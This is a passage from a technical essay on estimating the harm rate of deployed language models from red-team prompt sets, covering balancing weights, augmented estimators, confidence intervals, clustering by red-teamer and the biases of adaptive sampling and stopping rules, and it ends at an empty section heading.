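Weights that balance every function on the evaluator's list can still give the wrong harm rate. The harm probability may depend on something outside the list, which causes bias. A harmful output may also happen to fall on a prompt with a large weight, which is a source of variance. Bias and variance are easiest to analyse when nobody used the tested model's answers to choose the prompts, as when an evaluator runs an existing red-team set on a new model.

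### Imbalance and noise

Suppose a prompt has a harm probability of 0.01. Its outcome $Y$ is 1 or 0, so it differs from the probability by 0.99 if the output is harmful and by −0.01 if it isn't. Write $\varepsilon_i=Y_i-m(x_i)$ for this difference and $\bar m_T$ for the average harm probability over the target sample. When the weights average 1, the error of the weighted rate has three parts, as Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues showed in *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021):

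$$\hat\theta-\theta=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,m(x_i)-\bar m_T}_{\text{imbalance}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon_i}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\bar m_T-\theta}_{\text{target sampling}}.$$

Over repeated samples with the same covariates and weights, the noise averages to zero and the imbalance stays the same, so the imbalance is the bias. The evaluator can't compute it because $m$ is unknown.

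In the invented example, the four kinds of prompt differed in whether they involved a dangerous subject (A) and whether they used role-play (B), and the true harm rate was 115 per 100,000. Kullback–Leibler weights that balanced only A and B gave an expected estimate of 62. The shortfall of 53 comes entirely from the imbalance that remains after weighting. It would be the same for a red-team set ten times as large with the same mix of prompts.

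The last part of the error comes from random variation in which prompts end up in the target sample. In the example, a target sample of 1,000 prompts contributes a standard error of about 40 per 100,000, and a sample of 10,000 prompts contributes about 13. This is usually the easiest part of the error to reduce because these prompts need no judging.

### Exact unbiasedness and consistency

The weighted rate is exactly unbiased at any sample size in two situations. One is when the evaluator knows the selection propensities. For example, a company that keeps every flagged chat and a random one in a hundred of the others knows that these propensities are 1 and 0.01. It can weight each harmful output among the kept chats by 1 divided by its propensity, add up the weights, and divide by the total number of chats. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

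Dividing by the sum of the weights instead gives the Hájek estimator, which is only approximately unbiased. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) uses a toy example to show why statisticians often prefer it anyway. Ten units all have an outcome of 1. Nine have a selection probability of 1/2, and the tenth has a probability of 1/100,000. If four of the nine enter the sample, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 0.8. If the tenth enters as well, the estimate jumps to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate is 1 in both cases. For rare harms, the two estimators have almost the same large-sample variance, because the paper's variance formulas differ only in terms that contain the harm rate.

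The other situation is when the harm probability is a linear combination of the balanced functions, $m(x)=\gamma^\top\phi(x)$. The balance equations then give

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,m(x_i)=\gamma^\top\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\phi(x_i)=\gamma^\top\bar\phi_T=\bar m_T,$$

so the imbalance is zero in every sample. The evaluator doesn't need to know $\gamma$, and the formula for the weights can be completely wrong as a model of selection.

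This argument also requires the evaluator to choose the weights without looking at the outcomes. Suppose all four kinds of prompt are balanced, but the evaluator discards ordinary prompts for having extreme weights only after seeing that their outputs are harmful. Discarding one lowers the estimate by 934 per 100,000. Harmless ordinary prompts have the same weight but are kept, so the estimates would be 9 per 100,000 too low on average.

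Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that weights that balance every combination of yes-or-no features remove the bias for any harm probability, provided that such weights exist. But twenty features have more than a million combinations, and a red-team set of a thousand prompts can contain at most a thousand of them. The evaluator then has to assume that most high-order combinations matter little. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a compromise in which the weights match single features closely but may match combinations of many features less closely.

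Consistency is a weaker property. It means that the error tends to zero as both samples grow, but it does not bound the error in a sample of 1,000. Even the true density ratios would leave some imbalance in a particular sample, typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, the same order as the noise. This imbalance averages zero across samples, but Ben-Michael and colleagues warn that the imbalance left by estimated weights may not, even when those weights are close to the true ones.

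### Double robustness

Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, proved that Kullback–Leibler weights are consistent if selection is ignorable, there is overlap, and either the log of the density ratio or the harm probability is linear in the balanced functions. This result surprised them because Hainmueller's original description of the method includes neither linearity assumption.

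Both models fail in the four-cell example when the evaluator balances only A and B, because each omits their combination. If the odds ratio between A and B had been the same in the red-team set as in production, the Kullback–Leibler weights would have equalled the true density ratios, and the expected estimate would have been 115 despite the omission.

Double robustness gives less protection here than it might seem to, because the two models use the same list of functions, and leaving one combination off the list can make both wrong. This is likely in red-team data because attackers use certain combinations to make harm more probable, so the combinations that most affect the probability of harm are also the ones whose frequency attackers distort.

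### The augmented estimator

An evaluator can use a separate model of harm as well as the weights. Let $\hat m(x)$ be its predicted harm probability, from a regression or a machine-learning method, and let $N$ be the size of the target sample. The augmented estimator is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}=\frac1N\sum_{j\in T}\hat m(x_j)+\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\big[Y_i-\hat m(x_i)\big].$$

The first term is the average prediction for production. The second term corrects that average using the judged prompts. If the model predicts too little harm for role-play prompts, the residuals on those prompts are positive on average, and the second term raises the estimate to make up for the underprediction.

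The error splits as before, but the imbalance is now in $\hat m-m$, the model's mistakes, instead of in $m$ itself. If the evaluator fits both the weights and the model on other data, the bias is

$$E_S\big[(r(X)-w(X))\,(\hat m(X)-m(X))\big],$$

where $r$ is the true density ratio. The bias is zero if the weights are right or if the model is right. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the root-mean-square error of the weights times that of the model. If every weight is within 10% of the true ratio and every predicted probability is within 10% of the true probability, the bias is at most 1% of the harm rate.

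The bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This happens if each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, a rate that flexible machine-learning methods can sometimes reach. The product is only an upper bound on the bias, and Ben-Michael and colleagues note that the bias can be much smaller if the weights and the model are wrong on different kinds of prompt.

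In the four-cell example, suppose the harm model is right except that it predicts 0.15 instead of 0.2 for prompts with both features. Averaging its predictions over production gives a harm rate of 95 per 100,000. The Kullback–Leibler weights that balance only A and B give 62. The augmented estimator combines the model and the weights and gives 101, which is closer to the true rate of 115 than either estimate alone.

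Very bad weights can make the combined estimate far worse than an estimate from the harm model alone. The unconstrained squared-error weights are negative for prompts with both features, and combining them with the same harm model gives an estimate of about −1,940 per 100,000. Zhao and Percival cite Kang and Schafer, who pointed out that a doubly robust estimator can amplify bias when its models are wrong.

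### When augmentation changes nothing

If the harm model is linear in the functions that the weights already balance, adding it has no effect. Substituting $\hat m(x)=\hat\beta^\top\phi(x)$ into the augmented estimator gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}-\hat\theta=\hat\beta^\top\Big[\bar\phi_T-\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big]=0,$$

because the bracket contains the balance equations. Zhao and Percival use this identity in one of their proofs. The plain weighted average is already the augmented estimator for every linear model in those functions, which is why it inherits the protection of a harm model that nobody fitted.

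Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression*, extend the result to approximate balance. They take squared-error weights and a linear outcome model, which may be a penalised one such as ridge regression. The augmented estimate then equals the prediction of a single linear regression at the production averages, and the coefficient of feature $j$ in that regression is

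$$(1-a_j)\,\hat\beta_{\text{penalised},j}+a_j\,\hat\beta_{\text{OLS},j}.$$

OLS is unpenalized ordinary least squares, and $a_j$ is the fraction of the gap between the two samples in feature $j$ that the weights close. Role-play appears in 70% of the red-team prompts and 5% of production prompts. If approximate weights bring the red-team share down to 18%, they close 80% of the gap, and the role-play coefficient is 80% OLS.

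With exact balance, every $a_j$ is 1 and the penalised model has no effect on the estimate. An evaluator who fits a ridge regression to the four-cell data and augments it with exact squared-error weights on A and B gets −7,613 per 100,000, the same nonsensical answer as ordinary regression gives. This can happen by accident, since Bruns-Smith and colleagues found that automatic tuning sometimes sets the penalty on the weights to exactly zero. In a re-analysis of a well-known job-training dataset, the augmented estimator reduced to ordinary least squares for this reason.

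For non-negative squared-error weights, the equivalent regression uses only the prompts with positive weight. In the four-cell example, those are the 500 prompts that don't combine the two features, and a regression fitted to them gives 39 per 100,000, the same as the weights. With Kullback–Leibler weights and approximate balance, the equivalence is not exact. To gain anything from augmentation, an evaluator should use a harm model that contains something the weights leave out, such as a decision-tree model that finds combinations of features. *Augmented Minimax Linear Estimation* (2017) goes further by choosing weights to balance the mistakes the outcome model could plausibly make.

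The plain weighted average can also match the augmented one in large samples when $m$ isn't exactly linear, if the list of balanced functions grows with the sample. *Minimax Linear Estimation of the Retargeted Mean* (2019) lists several balancing methods for which statisticians have proved this. The bias of these methods becomes negligible relative to the standard error, and their variance reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, which is the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can achieve without assuming a particular form for $m$.

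*Imputation is all you need* gives a demanding set of conditions for the squared-error case. The functions must approximate both the harm probability and the inverse propensity increasingly well, the weights must stay bounded, and for common choices of $K$ functions, $K^2\log(2K)/n$ must tend to zero. Twenty features, their 190 pairs and the constant make 211 functions. With 1,000 prompts, the ratio is about 270, so the theorem is little reassurance for a red-team set of that size.

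### Effective sample size and rare harms

If the evaluator balances A, B and their combination, and knows the production shares exactly, the bias is zero and the only error is noise. The table treats the number of red-team prompts of each kind as fixed.

| Kind of prompt | Weight | Expected harmful outputs | Added to the estimate by one harmful output, per 100,000 | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
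| A and B | 0.008 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| A only | 0.08 | 2 | 8 | 1.4% |
| B only | 0.23 | 0.4 | 23 | 2.3% |
| Neither | 9.34 | 0.01 | 934 | 95.7% |

The standard error is about 95 per 100,000, nearly as large as the harm rate. Almost all of it comes from the 100 ordinary prompts. In about 99 of every 100 samples, none of these prompts produces a harmful output, so the estimate omits the 9 per 100,000 that ordinary prompts contribute in production. In the other sample, a harmful output raises the estimate by 934 per 100,000, to about nine times the true rate.

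Evaluators often summarise weights by the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is about 114 here. This understates the precision of the red-team sample, whose 1,000 prompts give an estimate as precise as about 1,256 prompts drawn uniformly from production, eleven times the effective sample size. The red-team sample's standard error is 95 per 100,000, compared with 107 for a uniform sample of 1,000.

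The formula is wrong here because it assumes every outcome has the same variance. If that variance is $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$, which is $\sigma^2$ divided by the effective sample size. But the outcome of a prompt with harm probability $m$ has variance $m(1-m)$, which is 0.16 for prompts with both features and 0.0001 for ordinary ones. In this example, the large weights fall on the prompts whose outcomes vary least. Khan and Ugander's variance formula also depends on which outcomes get the large weights, since it multiplies a function of the propensity by the squared outcome before averaging.

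The effective sample size also doesn't show when a higher harm probability among ordinary prompts makes the estimate less precise. If that probability were 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the weights would be the same and the effective sample size would still be 114. But the standard error would rise to 296 per 100,000, and the red-team sample would give only as much precision as about 226 uniform prompts.

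For a fixed number of prompts, the standard error is smallest when the number of each kind is proportional to that kind's production share times the standard deviation of its outcome. In the example, the best set of 1,000 has about 640 ordinary prompts, 110 with both features, 109 with A only and 141 with B only, and its standard error is 46 per 100,000. An evaluator who already has the red-team set can reduce the standard error from 95 to 36 by judging another 900 ordinary production prompts. A uniform sample of the same total size, 1,900 prompts, would have a standard error of 78.

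A better harm model doesn't help with this problem if the weights stay the same. The augmented estimator has the same noise term as the plain weighted average, so the standard error would still be 95 even with perfect predictions.

### Why normal intervals fail

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, intervals of this kind are valid in large samples if the imbalance is negligible, no weight dominates, and the noise does not have tails that are too heavy.

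The weights in the four-cell example look acceptable by this standard, since no prompt has more than 1% of the total squared weight. However, the noise is almost always near zero and very occasionally enormous, so a normal distribution describes it poorly. A harmful output from an ordinary prompt lies about 100 standard deviations from its expected value. For the normal approximation to work, the evaluator needs several harmful outputs among the prompts that carry most of the weight, but the expected number in this example is 0.01.

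The evaluator must also estimate the standard error from the same sample. When none of the ordinary prompts draws a harmful answer, their observed harm rate is zero, so they add nothing to the estimated variance. The evaluator then usually reports a standard error below 30 per 100,000 instead of the true 95. Based on the binomial probabilities, the nominal 95% interval contains the true harm rate in only about 75% of samples. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate lie entirely below it, so the evaluator would conclude that the model is safer than it is.

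### Prompts from the same red-teamer

These calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. A red-teamer who finds a successful trick will often write several versions of it, and those prompts tend to succeed or fail together. If each person writes $k$ prompts and the correlation between two outcomes from the same person is $\rho$, the variance of an unweighted average is multiplied by $1+(k-1)\rho$, which is called the design effect. With 20 red-teamers, 50 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so 1,000 prompts give the same variance as about 169 independent ones. Weighting can make this worse. If two people wrote all 100 ordinary prompts in the example, most of the estimate depends on the habits of those two.

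The remedy is to add up the weighted residuals for each red-teamer before squaring them:

$$\hat V=\frac1{n^2}\sum_g\Big(\sum_{i\in g} w_i\,[Y_i-\hat m(x_i)]\Big)^2,$$

where $g$ runs over red-teamers. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, study a variance estimate of this type for the augmented estimator with inverse-propensity weights. In their simulations, only the intervals that allowed for clustering covered the true average 95% of the time.

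They also tested the method on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations with human ratings (81,937 messages in 9,808 conversation trees after cleaning). They hid some of the ratings according to a logistic model, then tried to recover the averages over all ratings for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. Intervals from the remaining ratings alone missed the true averages. The augmented estimates were closer. For humour, the interval that assumed independence still missed the true average, but the wider interval that allowed for clustering contained it. This is useful evidence, but they decided which ratings to hide and knew which covariates mattered, whereas an evaluator of a real red-team set would do neither.

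Their theory also requires many clusters. The square of the largest cluster's size, divided by the total number of observations, must tend to zero. This ratio is 2.5 for 20 red-teamers with 50 prompts each, and 0.005 for 1,000 people with five prompts each. Zeng and colleagues suggest that balancing weights may be more stable than inverse propensities here, but leave the behaviour of balancing weights under clustering to future work.

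Several answers to one prompt also form a cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Of the 328 prompts Anthropic tested, four led the model to give a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic drew five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters for deployment is the harm rate per response, and the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

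### Zero observed harms

If an evaluator judges $n$ independent prompts and finds no harm, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, even though the true rate may be well above zero. An exact 95% upper bound on the true rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. Finding no harm in all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of adversarial requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%.

Kaur also asks how far such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either $p$ or half of $p$. A result with no harms multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

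$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

With 520 prompts and $p=0.1\%$, the factor is 0.77, so someone who started with even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of about 43%. The table shows how many prompts Kaur calculates are needed to meet each of three standards of evidence.

| Standard | $p=1\%$ | $p=0.1\%$ | $p=0.01\%$ | $p=0.001\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
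| Have less than a 5% chance of missing all harm at rate $p$ | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to meet all three standards when the harm rate is 1%, but only the weakest when it is 0.1%. At GPT-5.4's measured rate of unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide, 3.7 per 100,000 turns, a suite would need about 81,000 prompts to meet the second standard.

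In Kaur's analysis, null results can still be informative. With 520 prompts and $p=1\%$, finding no harm is stronger evidence for the lower rate than finding one harmful output would be. Below a rate of about 0.13%, however, a single harmful output is more informative than a null result.

The table's figures hold only if each prompt has the same chance of eliciting a harmful answer as a random production prompt. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On average, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how closely the benchmarks resemble the attacks that a deployed model receives. Without an assumption that links benchmark prompts to production prompts, finding zero harms on the benchmark puts no upper limit on the harm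 rate in deployment.

Weighting supplies such a link if overlap and ignorable selection hold, but the upper bound then depends on the weights. Suppose a new model gives no harmful output on any of the 1,000 prompts in the four-cell example. The valid upper bound on its overall harm rate is about 2.8%, whereas treating the prompts as a random sample of production prompts would give 0.3%. The valid bound is higher because 99% of the model's harm could come from ordinary requests, and only 100 of the prompts are ordinary. The results on those 100 are compatible with a harm probability of up to 2.95% for ordinary requests.

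Putting the effective sample size of 114 into the exact formula gives 2.6%, which is slightly too low. It is this close only because one kind of prompt has nearly all the weight. Kaur advises against this shortcut because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials. To show that ordinary requests contribute no more than 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 production prompts, the evaluator would need to test about 28,000 ordinary prompts without getting any harmful answers.

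## Bias and variance when the sampler reacts to the model's answers

Red-teamers usually read the model's last answer before they write the next prompt. After a refusal they may rephrase the request, and after a harmful answer they may try variations on what worked. A person or program that chooses prompts this way is an adaptive sampler. An evaluator can still get an exactly unbiased estimate of the harm rate from an adaptive sample if the sampler recorded the probability of each choice when making it. Without these probabilities, balancing weights can be accurate in large samples, but only if the covariates capture the features of the prompts that the sampler reacted to.

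### How reacting to answers biases the average

In this invented example, every prompt is of the same kind and has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer. A red-teamer sends one prompt, then sends a second with probability 0.9 if the first answer was harmful and 0.1 if it was harmless. The red-teamer then reports the share of answers that were harmful.

| First answer | Second prompt | Probability | Expected share of harmful answers |
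|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Sent | 0.09 | 55% |
| Harmful | Not sent | 0.01 | 100% |
| Harmless | Sent | 0.09 | 5% |
| Harmless | Not sent | 0.81 | 0% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives an expected share of 6.4%, well below the true 10%. The estimate is low because a harmful first answer is usually averaged with a second answer that is probably harmless, while a harmless first answer usually stands alone. The direction of the bias depends on the red-teamer's habits. If the two probabilities were swapped, so that the red-teamer usually moved on after a harmful answer and tried again after a harmless one, the expected share would be 13.6%.

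Covariate weights can't correct this, because both prompts have the same covariates and so get the same weight. The evaluator can correct it using the recorded probability with which the red-teamer sent the second prompt. The evaluator divides the second outcome by that probability, or counts it as zero if there was no second prompt, then adds the first outcome and divides the total by 2. The first outcome contributes 0.1 to the total on average. The second does too, because dividing by the probability exactly offsets the chance that the prompt was never sent, so the expected estimate is 10%.

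The evaluator has to divide by 2 even when the red-teamer sent only one prompt. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead, as the Hájek estimator does, gives 6.6% on average, which removes almost none of the bias. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence intervals for policy evaluation in adaptive experiments*, explain that a random denominator, unlike a fixed one, can be correlated with chance fluctuations in the outcomes.

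With many such campaigns, the evaluator can also remove the bias by pooling them. A campaign has 1.18 prompts and 0.118 harmful answers on average, so total harmful answers divided by total prompts approaches 10% as campaigns are added, while the average of the campaigns' separate rates stays at 6.4%.

### Recorded probabilities

The same correction works when there are several kinds of prompt and the sampler's probabilities change after every answer. Let $H_{t-1}$ be the history of prompts and outcomes before attempt $t$, and let $e_t(x)$ be the probability, given that history, that the sampler chooses a prompt of kind $x$. As before, $f_T(x)$ is the frequency of that kind in production and $m(x)$ its harm probability. Give the outcome of attempt $t$ the weight $f_T(X_t)/e_t(X_t)$. Its expected value given the past is

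$$E\left[\frac{f_T(X_t)}{e_t(X_t)}\,Y_t\,\Big|\,H_{t-1}\right]=\sum_x e_t(x)\,\frac{f_T(x)}{e_t(x)}\,m(x)=\sum_x f_T(x)\,m(x)=\theta.$$

The sampler's probabilities cancel, so every weighted outcome has mean $\theta$ whatever happened earlier. The average over any fixed number of attempts therefore also has mean $\theta$. Hadad and colleagues prove the general version. The augmented estimator is also unbiased, even if its harm model is badly wrong, as long as the evaluator fits that model only on earlier attempts.

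The proof requires $e_t(x)$ to be positive for every kind of prompt found in production. It also requires $m(x)$ to be the same at every attempt, so the model can't change between attempts. Within each kind, the sampler must choose wordings without regard to earlier answers. Assigning a human red-teamer a random topic with a recorded probability doesn't satisfy this last condition, because the red-teamer still words the prompt based on what has worked before.

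The simplest way to meet these requirements is to have a program draw individual prompts from a pool of $N$ production prompts and record the probability $e_t(j)$ of drawing prompt $j$. The weight is $1/(N e_t(j))$. The evaluator doesn't need covariates or an assumption of ignorable selection, because the recorded probabilities fully describe the selection. Active testing, a method for choosing which outputs to judge, works this way.

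Any positive sampling probability keeps the estimate unbiased, but small probabilities make it imprecise. In the earlier example with four kinds of prompt, a tenth of the 1,000 red-team prompts were ordinary ones, and the standard error was about 95 per 100,000. If an adaptive sampler cuts the probability of ordinary prompts to 0.01 because they rarely draw harmful answers, the standard error rises to about 300 per 100,000. At a probability of 0.001, one harmful answer to an ordinary prompt would add 93 percentage points to the estimate. An adaptive sampler therefore needs a floor, a minimum probability for every kind of prompt, even kinds that look unproductive.

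### Why normal intervals can fail

An unbiased estimate doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval. Hadad and colleagues show why with a two-stage trial that translates directly to red-teaming. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally likely to draw a harmful answer. The sampler splits the first half of its attempts evenly between them, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever kind drew more harmful answers. The evaluator wants to estimate the harm probability for one of the two kinds.

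If that kind happens to do better at first, the sampler chooses it with probability 0.9 in the second half, and otherwise with probability 0.1. With a good harm model, the variance of each weighted outcome is proportional to $1/e_t$, so it is nine times as large when the probability is 0.1. Over many repetitions, the estimate's distribution is a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, with heavier tails than a normal curve. A floor on the probabilities doesn't prevent this, because both probabilities are already well above zero and chance determines which one applies.

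*Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) analyses a version with a very short first stage, so nearly all the error comes from the second stage. If the evaluator used the overall standard deviation, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value in nearly every lucky run but in only about 86% of unlucky ones. Estimating the standard error from the run itself solves this problem, because the evaluator can tell from a run's data whether it was lucky.

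That remedy fails when the first stage is a fixed share of the campaign, such as half. The chance results that determine the later probabilities then also make up much of the final error, so a run's error is related to its standard error. Bibaut and Kallus show that in this case even a plain average divided by its standard error isn't normally distributed.

How much this matters depends on the sampler. If one kind of prompt is clearly more harmful, nearly every run will come to favour it and the sampling probabilities will soon settle. Bibaut and Kallus say that the adaptivity washes away in such cases. Hadad and colleagues warn against relying on this, since people often run adaptive experiments because their budget is too small to collect much data after the probabilities settle. A red team that stops soon after finding a successful attack has the same problem.

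### Weights that stabilise the variance

Hadad and colleagues restore normality by adding another set of weights. If $\hat\Gamma_t$ is the weighted outcome of attempt $t$, or its augmented version, their estimate is

$$\hat\theta_h=\frac{\sum_t h_t\,\hat\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t},$$

where $h_t$ may depend only on what happened before attempt $t$. In the two-stage trial, the variance of $\hat\Gamma_t$ is proportional to $1/e_t$. Choosing $h_t$ proportional to $\sqrt{e_t}$ makes the variance of $h_t\hat\Gamma_t$ the same at every attempt, so the variance of the numerator no longer depends on which kind did better. The error divided by its estimated standard error then approaches a normal distribution.

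These weights also reduce the influence of the noisiest outcomes. In the unlucky case of the two-stage trial, they lower the standard error by about a fifth. But $\sum_t h_t$ is random, which brings back some bias. By a calculation not in the paper, the average error of this estimate in the two-stage trial is a little over half that of the plain average. The bias shrinks to zero as the campaign grows, while the plain recorded-probability estimate is unbiased at any campaign size.

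The theorem also requires that the probability of sampling each kind of prompt fall no faster than $t^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1. Hadad and colleagues point out that the most efficient search algorithms break this rule by trying poor options too rarely. A red team that wants a valid interval therefore has to make more attempts with unpromising prompts than one that only wants to find attacks.

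They tested the method with three options, up to 100,000 attempts, and a floor of $t^{-0.7}/3$ on each option's probability. They plotted coverage without giving percentages, but described it as roughly correct for the stabilised intervals. Normal intervals around the plain average covered the true value far less often than they should have when the options were equally or almost equally good. The unweighted augmented estimator was unbiased but had large errors and wide intervals.

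In the longest runs, the worst option received only about 50 attempts when it was clearly inferior, and the normal approximation still worked. This result doesn't carry over to rare harms. The outcomes in these simulations varied continuously over a limited range, so 50 of them gave a useful estimate of the average. Fifty ordinary prompts, each with a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, would almost always produce no harm, and stabilising the variance can't make up for the lack of harmful cases in the sample.

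For a harm rate that covers many kinds of prompt, the natural choice is $h_t=1/\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the weighted outcome given the past. *Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands* (Leiner, Bibaut and colleagues, 2026) estimates $\sigma_t$ by reweighting earlier observations to match the sampler's current probabilities. It also recommends a burn-in period, whose observations the evaluator uses to fit the models but leaves out of the estimate.

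One simulation study compared methods in a pricing problem with 50,000 observations per run and 2,000 runs. One sampler mostly offered the price with the highest estimated revenue, and intervals from ordinary inverse-probability weighting had nearly the right coverage. Another sampler repeatedly tested a hypothesis about how customers respond to price and changed its behaviour when the test rejected the hypothesis. Intervals from ordinary weighting then covered the true value too rarely, while coverage with the stabilised version stayed close to 95%. A red team that drops a theory about the model's weaknesses when the evidence goes against it resembles the second sampler.

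Another approach is to keep the non-normal distribution and work out its shape. *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments* (Niu and Ren, 2026) does this by simulation for designs with a pilot and one follow-up stage. Neither its tests nor those based on normality were always more powerful. With discrete outcomes, such as harmful-or-harmless labels, a test based on normality could do better.

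Adaptive sampling can also link one red-teamer's results to another's. The cluster-based variance estimate for fixed selection adds up each red-teamer's residuals and treats different people as independent, which is wrong if they share successful attacks in a common channel. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2022) studies health apps that learn from all their users and adjust each user's treatment accordingly. It proves that the usual variance estimate can be too small in this setting and derives a correction. The correction requires a formula for how the shared data change later choices, which is available when a program makes those choices but not when people make them after reading one another's messages.

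### Stopping after a harmful answer

A red-teamer may also react to the answers by deciding when to stop. Suppose each prompt again has a harm probability of 10% and each campaign ends at its first harmful answer. A campaign with $N$ attempts reports a rate of $1/N$. The expected rate is

$$E\left[\frac1N\right]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac1n\,(0.9)^{n-1}(0.1)=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\log\frac{1}{0.1}\approx25.6\%.$$

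One campaign in ten succeeds on its first attempt, for a success rate of 100%, which raises the average across campaigns. Covariate weights again do not correct this. But campaigns average ten attempts and one harmful answer each, so total harmful answers divided by total attempts tends to 10% over many campaigns. An evaluator who has the attempt counts should use this pooled rate instead of averaging the campaigns' success rates.

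Pooling isn't possible with a single campaign. If the true harm rate is 10% and the campaign ends at the second harmful answer, the usual estimate of $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of attempts, has an expected value of about 16.5%. Leaving out the final attempt, which had to be harmful for the campaign to stop there, gives $1/(N-1)$, whose expected value is exactly 10%. This correction requires knowing the stopping rule, and red teams also stop because of deadlines, boredom or a finding that seems serious enough to report.

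A confidence sequence lets the evaluator look at the results after every prompt and stop at any point, even without a stopping rule specified in advance. As Cook, Mishler and Ramdas (2024) define it, a confidence sequence provides an interval at every sample size, and with probability at least 95% all of these intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval, by contrast, assumes a sample size chosen in advance.

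This protection makes the intervals wider. In Hadad and colleagues' simulations, confidence sequences around the plain average were conservative and often wide. Intervals for weighted harm rates are wider still, because they must allow for a harmful answer to a prompt with a very large weight. In the four-kind example, ordinary prompts have a weight of 9.34 when the sampler gives them a probability of 0.1. With 1,000 attempts, the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, which uses only the largest possible weight, gives an interval of plus or minus 40 percentage points. A sharper inequality that also uses the true variance gives plus or minus 2.3 points, still about 20 times the harm rate. Both intervals are for a single fixed sample size and would be wider if they had to hold at every stopping time.

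When there are few kinds, confidence sequences have the further advantage of not needing recorded probabilities. An evaluator can compute one for each kind from its plain average and combine them using the production shares. Hadad and colleagues note that such sequences are valid however the sampler chooses, so they work even if it makes no random choices.

### Fitting weights to the pooled sample

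Most red-team data doesn't include the sampling probabilities, but the evaluator can still fit balancing weights to all the prompts after sampling ends, as with a fixed sample. No published paper on adaptive sampling works out how these weights behave, but the earlier split of the error into imbalance, noise and target sampling explains most of their behavior.

If the harm probability is linear in the balanced functions, the imbalance is still zero. This is an algebraic result about the sampled prompts, so it holds however the sampler chose them.

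The noise is different. It equals $\frac1n\sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i=Y_i-m(x_i)$. With fixed selection, the covariates say nothing about $\varepsilon_i$, so each term has mean zero. With an adaptive sampler, the outcome of prompt $i$ influences which prompts come later, and those prompts help determine the weight $w_i$. Since $\varepsilon_i$ still has mean zero on its own,

$$E[w_i\,\varepsilon_i]=\operatorname{Cov}(w_i,\varepsilon_i),$$

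which need not be zero.

A three-prompt campaign shows the effect. Suppose half of production prompts are about weapons and half are about medicine, each with a 10% probability of harm. The first prompt is about weapons and the second is about medicine. The third is about weapons with probability 0.9 if the first answer was harmful and 0.1 if it wasn't; otherwise, it is about medicine. The evaluator gives each subject half the total weight, so balance is exact.

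The first prompt has a weight of 1.5 if the third prompt is about medicine, but only 0.75 if it is about weapons, because the two weapons prompts then share the weight. A harmful first answer therefore usually halves its own weight. The expected rate for weapons is 6.4%, by the same arithmetic as in the two-prompt example. The expected rate for medicine is 10%, because the choice of the third prompt doesn't depend on the answer about medicine. The overall expected estimate is 8.2%, and the whole shortfall of 1.8 percentage points comes from the noise.

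This bias shrinks in larger samples, but the standard error shrinks at the same rate. In the two-stage campaign with these two subjects, where the favourite gets 90% of the second half, a large-sample approximation for 1,000 prompts puts the expected balancing estimate about 0.25 percentage points below the true 10%, with a standard error of about 1.0 points. With 100,000 prompts, the figures are 0.025 and 0.1 points. In both cases the estimate is low by about a quarter of a standard error on average, so collecting more data doesn't centre the confidence interval on the true rate.

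Using recorded probabilities would remove the bias in this example but raise the standard error to about 1.3 points. Stabilising the variance would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points. The balancing weights therefore have a smaller typical error than either alternative, even though they are biased. An evaluator with recorded probabilities should use them when an unbiased estimate is essential or when the covariates may have missed something. But if the covariates are adequate and every kind of prompt has many attempts, lacking recorded probabilities isn't necessarily a serious loss.

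### When the average probability settles

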